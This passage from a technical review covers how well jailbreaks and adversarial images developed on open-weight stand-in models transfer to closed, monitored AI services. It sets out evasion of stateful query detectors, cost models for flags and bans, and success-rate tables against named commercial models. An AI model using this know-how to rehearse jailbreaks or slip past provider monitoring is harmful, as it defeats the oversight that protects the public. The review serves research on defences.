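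A larger test gave much lower rates than the digit experiments. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) used 180 combinations of stand-in, training data and attack method to alter photographs, which they sent to four commercial services. On average, Google's service mislabelled 23.2% of them, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%. Mao and colleagues treat these averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect. The better attack methods scored seven or eight percentage points above the baseline method. The services' labels included the stand-in's particular mistake only 3% to 10% of the time. This rate is probably the better comparison for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs a specific kind of answer and not just any unusual one.

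Photographs are harder to work with than digits, so the lack of live queries doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results. Many laboratory results are also too favourable to the attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that most published tests of transfer used a stand-in model and a target with overlapping training data, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

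### Detecting the search

Attackers can also skip the stand-in and search on the live service, sending one slightly altered image after another. In 2019 this often took thousands of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that services look for runs of similar images instead of judging each image alone. The detector stores an account's recent queries and measures how close each new one is to its 50 nearest neighbours. If it is too close to them, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger the detector.

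They counted how many times the detector caught an attacker before the attacker produced one successful image, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. Two standard attacks needed 288 and 6,377 accounts on average. The most successful attack that disguised its queries needed 97. An attack that used live queries to build a local stand-in needed 82, but it worked only 14% of the time.

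An attacker who somehow knew when the next query would trigger the detector could stop and wait for the service to delete its records. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 such waits would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. The delay is proportional to how long the service keeps queries, so this kind of detector would cause no delay if the service kept none.

None of this works against an attacker who does the whole search elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", meaning those prepared entirely offline, so they paired it with a classifier trained on altered images made with other models. This cut the success rate of one common transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, and of a more elaborate one from 59.1% to 16.4%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

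Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) later argued in *PubDef* that real attackers mostly work from publicly available models, and designed a defence for that case. They tested it against 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was right 62% of the time under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best earlier defence, and it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images. Defenders can use public models too, so a provider of closed language models could likewise prepare its defences using attacks developed on popular open-weight models.

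The detectors were easier to evade than they first appeared. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four of them, including the 2019 original, with an adaptive attack that learns from the detector's rejections. The attack's success rate went from almost 0% against the best detector to almost 100% against all four. Making a detector stricter also makes it flag more innocent customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how much detection is possible at a given rate of false alarms.

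Newer detectors have done better against the same adaptive attack. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports catching it within about three queries on average and reducing its success rate to zero. In the tests of *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), the attack still succeeded, but only by adding so much noise to the image that it was of little use. Both results come from the detectors' own designers, as the good early results did, so it is too soon to say that defenders have won. Even if they have, these detectors only catch people who search for adversarial images on the live service.

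### What a flag costs the attacker

For years, researchers judged an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, objected that this treats all queries as equally expensive. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter can upload any number of holiday photos without trouble, but each picture that the filter flags may count towards a ban. They proposed measuring an attack by

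cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the small cost of any query, and c_flagged the cost of a flag.

The existing attacks did poorly by this measure, since the filter flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that do more of their searching with images the filter accepts. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, the original attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The stealthier version took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. It made 86 more queries and drew 93 fewer flags, so it is better for an attacker who considers a flag about as bad as an extra query, or worse.

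Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of Facebook and Twitter to estimate that a flag really costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Facebook restricted accounts for a day after seven violations. If an attacker abandons each account at that point, the stealthier attack uses up about 12 accounts and the original about 25. They consider some of their other attacks probably impractical because these saved fewer flags and needed hundreds of times more queries in total.

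They call transfer attacks "perfectly stealthy" but limited in their success, and count them as making no queries to the target. That count is slightly too low for a jailbreak, because the finished prompt can still fail on the live service. If a share p of prepared attempts works, and the attempts are independent, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before the first success. At the rates Mao and colleagues measured, the attacker would fail about 3 times against Google's service and 15 times against Alibaba's. Both figures are far below the 79 flags triggered by the stealthier live search, though the comparison is rough because the attacks in the two studies targeted different services.

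So even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker. If each failed attempt carries a 2% risk of detection, the invented figure used earlier, an attacker whose attempts work 6.4% of the time has about a 77% chance of succeeding before being detected. At a success rate of 23.2%, the chance is about 94%.

These odds assume independent attempts. Someone with one particular picture has worse odds if every version of it fails for the same reason. The same is true of a jailbreak developer whose prompts all rely on one trick.

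## Jailbreaks carried from open-weight to closed models, 2023 to 2026

Jailbreaks for chat models also carry over from one model to another, and the published transfer rates vary about as widely as those for images. Researchers who developed jailbreaks on open-weight models and sent them to closed ones reported success rates from zero to 90%. Some of this spread arises because some providers' models resist much better than others. The rest comes from differences between studies in the definition of success, the number of tries allowed and the questions used.

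### The suffixes of 2023

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first reliable transfer of automatically generated jailbreaks. Their program searched for suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text that made open-weight models more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They developed the suffixes on 25 requests, using up to four small chat models (two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco) as stand-ins for closed models. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

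| Target | No attack | One suffix, developed on all four stand-ins | At least one of four suffixes works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (the "instant" version) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's overview of its experiments gives somewhat higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The PaLM 2 rates come from a lenient test, because the researchers collected eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The 66.0% rate therefore allows up to 32 answers per request.

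Best-of-four rates overstate how well the attack would work for someone trying to avoid failures. On GPT-4, 53% of the requests failed with all four suffixes. An attacker who tried every suffix on 30 such requests would get about 64 refusals from the requests that never succeeded alone, and about 117 on Claude 2. Rehearsing privately would have hidden the search for these suffixes, but using them on the better-defended models would still have produced many visible refusals.

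One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, the weakest target, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them answered. A transfer rate for unchanged prompts can therefore understate what a person with a half-working jailbreak could do with a few more live queries.

GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

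### Doubts in 2024

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether a suffix found on one model would work on most others, as many people had concluded from the 2023 result. They rebuilt suffixes with the same method and stand-in models, three for each combination of stand-ins, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. This is a fairer measure than the raw success rate because some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix.

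The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero, even though the researchers tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used to develop them. All three models had undergone preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to jailbreak.

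Developing the suffixes directly on preference-trained models didn't help much. Suffixes made for Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Of three suffixes developed on both versions together, two got no harmful answers from either.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't dispute the original measurements. They say suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models may exist, but argue that the method doesn't find them reliably.

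*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues nearly the opposite, that these suffixes are inherently universal and transferable even when developed on a single model with a single request. Both claims could be right, because the best result of many runs can be much better than an average over three. An attacker on a private machine can do many runs, but picking out the suffix that works on a closed model is harder, because the attacker can only guess from how it does on other open models.

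The number of tries matters at least as much as the suffix. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) transferred suffixes from GPT-4 to Claude models. GPT-4 is a closed model, so this wasn't private rehearsal, but it shows how much success rates can vary. On Claude 2.0, the rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the layout of the request and the number of restarts, which went up to 100. Claude 2 had resisted nearly everything in 2023, but the 2.1% success rate recorded then reflected the limits of that attack more than the model's robustness. Claude 2.1 had a 0% rate in every setting, while two of the later Claude 3 models had rates close to 100% with 100 restarts.

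Image jailbreaks seemed to transfer even less. Some chat models accept pictures, and an attacker can alter a picture until the model complies with the harmful request that accompanies it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported negative results in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. According to a later team's summary, the attacks often failed after minor changes to a model's architecture.

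### Four studies from 2026

Newer attacks have mostly given up meaningless suffixes for fluent text, and their transfer rates to closed models are higher.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refined 169 prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then sent them to closed models without adapting them to any target. It refined the prompts in two ways and reports the average. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods, including the 2023 suffixes, using the smaller Qwen3-8B as the stand-in.

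*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as its stand-in. The researchers took 40 attacks that had received the top harm score on that model and replayed them word for word. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2-VL-7B to develop a single image for use with any harmful request.

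AdvBench, HarmBench and SafeBench in the table are public collections of harmful requests.

| Study | Stand-in | Target | Success rate | Live tries per question | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 1, averaged over two versions | 169 of their own |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | same | same |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% | same | same |
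| | | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% | same | same |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | same | same |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% | same | same |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% (2023 suffixes) to 64.0% (best method) | 1, with prompts that had worked on the stand-in | AdvBench |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% to 71.3% | same | same |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 1, with prompts that had fully worked on the stand-in | 40 attacks on HarmBench requests |
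| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | same | same |
| | | GPT-5 | 70.0% | same | same |
| | | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | same | same |
| | | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | same | same |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) | 1 | Part of AdvBench and SafeBench |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) | same | same |

Claude models resisted best in the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, even though the two teams used different stand-ins, questions and graders. That agreement is stronger evidence than any single rate in the table. Differences between rows from separate studies are much weaker evidence. The gap between GPT-5 (70%) and GPT-5.1 (33%) probably reflects two kinds of attack and two ways of choosing prompts rather than a big improvement between the models. Newer models did not steadily improve in Wu and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.1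 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 but slightly better than the older GPT-4o (36.3%), and Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 70% success rate for GPT-5 depends heavily on the scoring. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 5 and counted a 4 as a success, meaning a nearly complete answer that a competent person could finish with modest extra research. All 40 attacks had scored 5 on the stand-in, but only 7 scored 5 on GPT-5 (17.5%), 9 on Gemini 3 Flash (22.5%), 3 on Claude Opus 4.7 (7.5%) and 2 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5%). Most of the attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 therefore produced less complete answers there than on the stand-in. The lower figures are the better guide for an attacker who needs correct and complete instructions.

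On the stand-in model, gpt-oss-120B, the attack scored 4 or more on 40% of questions with 10 attempts per question, and on 90% with 100 attempts. On a monitored service, the provider would have been able to see most of those attempts fail. After the private search, the closed model received one query per attack.

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the 2023 suffixes did poorly partly because they often failed on the open-weight stand-in, Qwen3-8B. Every rate reported for the seven methods is a multiple of 1/150, so they probably tried each method on 150 questions. If so, the suffixes worked 32 times on Qwen3-8B, and 3 of those 32 prompts (9%) also worked on o4-mini. The same calculation for the best method gives 96 of 144 (67%). An older method, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, worked only 48 times on Qwen3-8B, but 41 of those 48 prompts (85%) also worked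 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 74% for the best method. These shares matter more than the published rates to an attacker who sends only prompts that have already worked on the stand-in.

Cui and colleagues' image attack shows why a no-attack baseline is useful. On GPT-5, their picture raised the success rate from 24% to 26%, which is one more question if the set had about 50, as the rates suggest. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%, perhaps because the strange picture made the model more cautious. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken 26% and 20% as evidence of moderate transfer. The picture worked better on smaller closed models, where the average rate rose from 20% to 32%. Wu and colleagues report success rates for their unrefined prompts only on open models, so it is unclear how much of their 21% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from refining the prompts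 on the stand-in model.

All of these targets are older than GPT-6 Astra. In the refusal test described earlier, nearly all the biological prompts that had gotten past GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Astra. Those prompts came from testing on related closed models rather than an open-weight one, but the result suggests that a transfer rate measured on last year's model may be badly out of date.

### Why the rates may mislead

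Public question sets poorly match the harms that safety arguments cover. According to Davies, the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it on other harmful requests. AdvBench mixes misinformation, harassment, violence and general crime, so a high attack success rate on it mostly shows that a model's defences against those other requests are weak. Wu and colleagues' own set includes even milder material. Two of their worked examples are a request about tax planning and a satire about social status.

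The choice of question set alone can change the result a great deal. On Qwen2.5-14B itself, one version of Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 37% of the questions in JailbreakBench (another public collection), 56% of those in HarmBench and 72% of those in their own set. Meade and colleagues also criticize AdvBench as repetitive, noting that 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb". A jailbreak that works on one of these requests will probably work on most of the others, which makes it look more universal than it is.

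For the closed models in their main results, Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful requests, partly for ethical reasons and partly to reduce the risk that providers would blacklist the researchers. Their concern about blacklisting is a small sign that people who attack these services take bans seriously. The resulting rates therefore can't be assumed to apply to the most harmful requests.

Grading can overstate how well jailbreaks work in several ways. The 2023 study checked answers for particular strings of text. Meade and colleagues call this method brittle and replaced it with a model trained to recognise harmful content. Later studies use language models as graders, which can be quite accurate. Lin and colleagues found that theirs agreed with the majority of three people on 96 of 100 answers, but the people and the model judged only whether an answer was harmful. An answer can be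 harmful in tone but wrong in every detail, which would make it useless to someone trying to build a weapon.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B both as the stand-in and as the grader. They kept only attacks with top scores, so they may have picked some whose answers the grader had overrated. That would make the stand-in look easier to break than it is and might explain part of the drop on the closed models.

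None of these tests measures how jailbreaks perform against a model guarded by a strong safeguard classifier. Providers aim their strictest classifiers at areas such as biological weapons, and most of the public test questions fall outside those areas. Researchers also can't see which filters they are facing. Zou and colleagues noticed what seemed to be a content filter on Claude's chat website that was absent from the API, so the same prompt could meet different defences on the same model. Wu and colleagues list filtering among several possible reasons for the low success rates on closed models, and say that their experiments can't separate them. Meade and colleagues mostly leave closed models out of their discussion because these models may have unseen filters and providers may have quietly patched them against published attacks. Because of such patching, a new, unpublished jailbreak might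 work better than the 2023 suffixes do today.

Researchers who propose new attacks also have an incentive to show them at their best. Cui and colleagues call their attack highly effective and report an average success rate of 32% on smaller closed models in the main text, but put their results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an appendix. Lin and colleagues ran the six competing methods themselves, and a team usually tunes its own method more carefully than its rivals'. Wu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they report their highest rate on a closed model, 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro, only in an appendix. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to state how many runs they made and to test on many models, which would make selective reporting easier to spot.

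Easy questions, lenient graders and selective reporting make transfer look more successful than it is. But the tests can also understate it, because they mostly send one unchanged prompt per question, while a real attacker could reword a near miss, as the researcher with 30 seconds per request did. The safest reading is that transferred jailbreaks often get past closed models' refusal training, that their success varies by provider, and that no published rate can be used directly as t in the earlier calculation.

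### How much a success at home reveals

An attacker who practises privately on an open-weight model has to guess from the results whether a prompt will work on a closed one. FAR.AI, which published Davies's talk, says in its summary that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If almost any prompt works on the open-weight model, a success there is weak evidence that the prompt will work on the closed model.

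The figure needs some care because it appears only in the written summary. In the talk, Davies explains the gap by saying that attackers can change an open model's parameters directly and remove its guardrails. That doesn't help someone testing jailbreaks for a closed model, who needs the open model's refusals intact. The gap may be much smaller than 15 for attacks that use only prompts.

An easily jailbroken stand-in filters out few of the prompts that will later fail where the provider can see them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of an attacker's drafts would work on the closed target, and all of these also work on the stand-in. If 75% of all drafts work on the stand-in, keeping only those raises the share that will work on the target from 5% to just 6.7%. If only 10% work on the stand-in, the share rises to 50%.

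Transfer between open models fits this pattern. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken one of four open models and tried them on the others. Prompts from Qwen3-8B, the easiest to break, worked on gpt-oss-120B 2% of the time, and prompts from Llama 3.1 70B worked on it 6% of the time. Prompts from gpt-oss-120B worked on the other three models, which were all easier to break, 46% to 72% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain this, since prompts from the 70B Llama model worked on the much smaller gpt-oss-20B only 8% of the time.

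Refining a jailbreak further on the stand-in can make it work less well on other models. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, the suffix transferred better during the first half of the search and then less well, although it kept improving slightly on the models used to develop it. Wu and colleagues found something similar with their two versions. The version that did better on Qwen2.5-14B, by 72% to 48%, did worse on every other model they tried. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 16.1%, while the other version reached 25.5%.

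Better refusal training makes open-weight models safer for people who use them unchanged, but it probably also makes them more useful for rehearsing jailbreaks meant for closed models, because getting past strong refusals is a harder test of a prompt.

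## A study of twenty models on when jailbreaks transfer

Success rates on closed models don't explain why a jailbreak works on one model and fails on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for an explanation using only open-weight models, so that they could inspect both the stand-in and the target. In a talk on this work, Angell (2026) said one reason an attacker would want a stand-in is to avoid being banned, and mentioned that AI companies had emailed some researchers to ask what they were doing.

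The study covers 20 models from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma), with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak strategies to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in total. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Each model could act as a stand-in for each of the other 19, which gave 380 ordered pairs.

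### Strength and success

Angell and colleagues calculate two numbers from a prompt's ten scores. Its strength is the average score and its success is the highest score:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

Jailbreaks can rank in opposite orders on success and strength. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0.9 once and 0 the other nine times, while another scores 0.7 every time. The erratic one has higher success (0.9 against 0.7) but much lower strength (0.09 against 0.7). An attacker who can make only one live query would much prefer the steady one. If the erratic one behaved the same way on a monitored service, it would fail nine times on average before it worked, and the service could flag each failure.

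Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got at least one 0 and one 1. Angell now thinks that even ten answers are "nowhere near enough". A jailbreak that works once in 100 tries has about a 90% chance of failing all ten times. A provider that answers millions of prompts should worry about such rare successes, but they are of little use to an attacker trying to avoid failures.

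The study used a prompt's strength on the stand-in to predict whether it would work on the target, and counted it as working if its success on the target was at least 0.5. A prompt could therefore count as transferring even if the target refused nine times out of ten, which is a more generous standard than a cautious attacker would use.

### How alike two models are

Angell and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text internally. If so, models that represent text in similar ways should have the same weaknesses.

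As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the numbers at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt they then listed the 100 others whose numbers were closest to it, its nearest neighbours. Two models are similar if their lists overlap:

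overlap = entries on both lists / entries on at least one list

If two lists of 100 share 60 entries, they contain 140 different entries together, so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The study pools the lists for all 10,000 prompts. Two lists drawn at random would share about one entry, for an overlap of roughly 0.005. The researchers rarely saw an overlap above 0.5, which requires about 67 shared entries.

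Because this measure compares neighbours and not the numbers themselves, it works for models of very different sizes. But the researchers chose the four-fifths point because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker on new models.

An audience member at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection, that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell agreed that one could construct counterexamples, but replied that finding a correlation with harmless prompts alone is the more impressive result. The study doesn't include this case, because all 20 models had been through safety training. An attacker choosing a stand-in would still have to consider it, because similarity on harmless text doesn't guarantee similar refusals.

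### What the twenty models showed

The study uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the stand-in predicts its success on the target. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had higher strength on the stand-in than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that strength separates the two groups perfectly.

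No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high one, so similarity seems to be enough for strong transfer but not necessary for it. Angell said in the talk that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

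Most prompts that look strong on the stand-in can still fail on the target, even when AUROC is high. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts work on the target. All 100 are strong on the stand-in, but so are 1,000 of the prompts that fail. AUROC is then about 0.95, but ten out of eleven prompts that looked strong on the stand-in fail on the target. How many failures the provider sees depends on how well the target resists jailbreaks in general, which AUROC doesn't measure.

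Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, which hides the asymmetry that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found between well-defended and weak models. An attacker cares only about transfer from the open-weight model to the closed one.

Similarity between models also partly reflects family. In the talk, Angell noted that models from different families were less similar, and that models in the same family may share training data or have learned from one another. Results from Wu and colleagues indicate that family alone doesn't determine how well jailbreaks transfer. Their prompts, refined on Qwen2.5-14B, worked 56.5% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but also 50.2% of the time on the smallest Llama they tried and only 35.5% on the smallest Qwen2.5. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' OpenAI stand-in also worked no better against OpenAI's GPT-5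 than against Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Angell and colleagues also tried to show that similarity causes transfer. They found that jailbreaks developed on a stand-in transferred better when the stand-in had been trained on the target's answers to harmless prompts. Against a monitored service, an attacker would need live queries to collect those answers, and copying the experiment would take 52,000 of them. No single query would look suspicious, but the provider could notice the volume. The experiment covered three pairs of models, each trained once, and Angell described some of the gains as marginal.

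That is fairly thin evidence for a causal claim, yet the claim has become stronger. In the 2025 title, similarity and strength only "predict" transfer, but the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Angell was more careful in the talk, saying that similarity might stand in for some other cause.

### Attacks on text and attacks on a model's internals

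In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for why only some kinds of attack transfer between models. An attacker can change a model's input, such as the words of a prompt, or, if the model is open-weight, directly change the numbers inside it. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on the internals transfer only if the two models' internal numbers are arranged in nearly the same way.

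They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model computes the same output, but its internal numbers are a rotated version of the first model's. Any change to x then affects both models' outputs equally. But if the attacker adds the same change δ to each model's internal numbers, the first model's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

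If the rotation is random, the best possible attack on the first model pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. The size of its effect on the second model, as a share of its effect on the first, averages about

√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 4,096, the width of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues point out that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the proof shows only how such attacks can fail to transfer.

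Their results are mostly consistent with it. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images transferred between the classifiers, but alterations to the internal numbers mostly didn't. Jailbreaks made by inserting numbers directly into a language model also failed on independently developed models, but worked across 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had trained further in different ways.

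This theory explains why earlier researchers had so little success with image jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues say that a picture acts like an attack on a model's internals, because many chat models each use their own component to convert pictures into internal numbers, whereas text reaches different models in much the same form. A 2026 version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls alignment of internal geometry "the deciding mechanism". The theory fits Cui and colleagues' result on GPT-5, where their picture worked hardly better than no attack, but it fits less well with the moderate gains they reported on smaller closed models.

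The two teams measure similarity differently, so one can say that text jailbreaks transfer when internal representations are similar while the other says they can transfer when representations differ. Rotating all of a model's internal numbers leaves every prompt with the same nearest neighbours, so the two models in the proof would have a perfect overlap of 1. Both results are therefore compatible with the idea that models which group prompts in the same way have the same weaknesses to text, even if their internal numbers look very different.

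Privately rehearsing attacks on an open-weight model's internals is therefore of little use against a closed model. For text attacks, the theory predicts only that transfer is possible. When Gupta and colleagues developed suffixes on two chat models and tried them on 14 others, the success rate of a single suffix could range from 0 to 100% depending on the model.

### One weakness or several

Researchers also disagree about what jailbreaks exploit inside a model. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that prompts developed on a small Llama 2 model almost never worked on GPT-4, and conjectured that models understand harmfulness differently because their designs, data and training differ. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) suggests that different kinds of jailbreak may work through a common mechanism within a model. Angell thinks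 there are probably several mechanisms. Suffixes seem to suppress the model's internal signal for refusing, while role-play and appeals to authority make its training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless.

Angell's account could explain why jailbreaks still transfer between some dissimilar models. Developers train nearly all chat models to be helpful, so a prompt that exploits helpfulness may work on many of them even if they represent text differently. Persona-based prompts were in fact the most successful and transferable in the study, ahead of suffixes and ciphers.

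*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) identifies three statistical properties that strongly correlate with suffix transfer. They concern how requests and suffixes affect a model's tendency to refuse, and one of them depends on the request without a suffix. If that is right, jailbreaks transfer less easily for some requests than for others, whichever suffix the attacker uses.

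### The part that is luck

More recent evidence indicates that jailbreaks are partly "idiosyncratic quirks" of individual models, contrary to what Angell and colleagues concluded. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text and made two copies of each model. They gave all the copies the same safety training, with the examples in one of two orders, and sent every copy each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

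In the table, a jailbreak is reliable if a model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The last column shows how often the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model also worked on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation in which prompts work | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Effect of the best tenth, relative to the first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
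| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Training models on the same text hardly helped jailbreaks transfer between them unless they also came from the same training run. Even repeating a run from the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because of tiny differences in how the hardware computes. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for two copies of one run.

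An attacker therefore gains little from a stand-in trained on the same sort of text as the target. A stand-in from the target's own pretraining run would work much better, but a company that keeps a model closed has little reason to publish one. The last column is less reassuring for providers, because the most effective prompts kept more than 90% of their effect even between models that shared neither training text nor a pretraining run.

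The rates for closed models are probably lower. All 150 models had learned to refuse in the same way, but a stand-in and a closed model from different companies would have learned differently. The automatic grader also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, which the researchers lowered to 28% after checking them. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of a commercial one.

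### What an outsider can't measure

All the targets in Angell and colleagues' study were open-weight models too, the newest from 2024, and none had a safeguard classifier. The same grader scored the answers of both the stand-in and the target, so if it overrated a certain style of answer, transfer could have looked more predictable than it is.

Measuring similarity requires the target's internal numbers, which no monitored provider gives out. This is the bigger obstacle for an attacker, who can compare open-weight models with one another but can't tell which is closest to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

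Behaviour might serve as a substitute. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a model's responses to 50 random jailbreak prompts were enough to identify its pretraining run from among 75 with 98% accuracy. But this took 20 answers per prompt, or 1,000 queries. On a monitored service, many of those queries would be refused jailbreak attempts, which private testing is supposed to avoid. The method also worked between models with the same kind of safety training, which a closed model and an open-weight one are unlikely to share.

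Providers, by contrast, can measure how similar their own model is to every popular open-weight model and see which would make the best stand-ins. They can also use AUROC to test how well a prompt's strength on the stand-in predicts its success on their own model, and count how many of the prompts that look strong on the stand-in work on their model.

Angell and colleagues recommend that developers put more effort into classifiers outside the model, because they think stronger refusal training can't fix the underlying weakness. Their evidence doesn't fully support that claim, since Astra refuses much better than its predecessor. But separate classifiers would still make jailbreaks harder to rehearse, especially if providers keep the classifiers different from public models.

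## Three tests of systems guarded by classifiers

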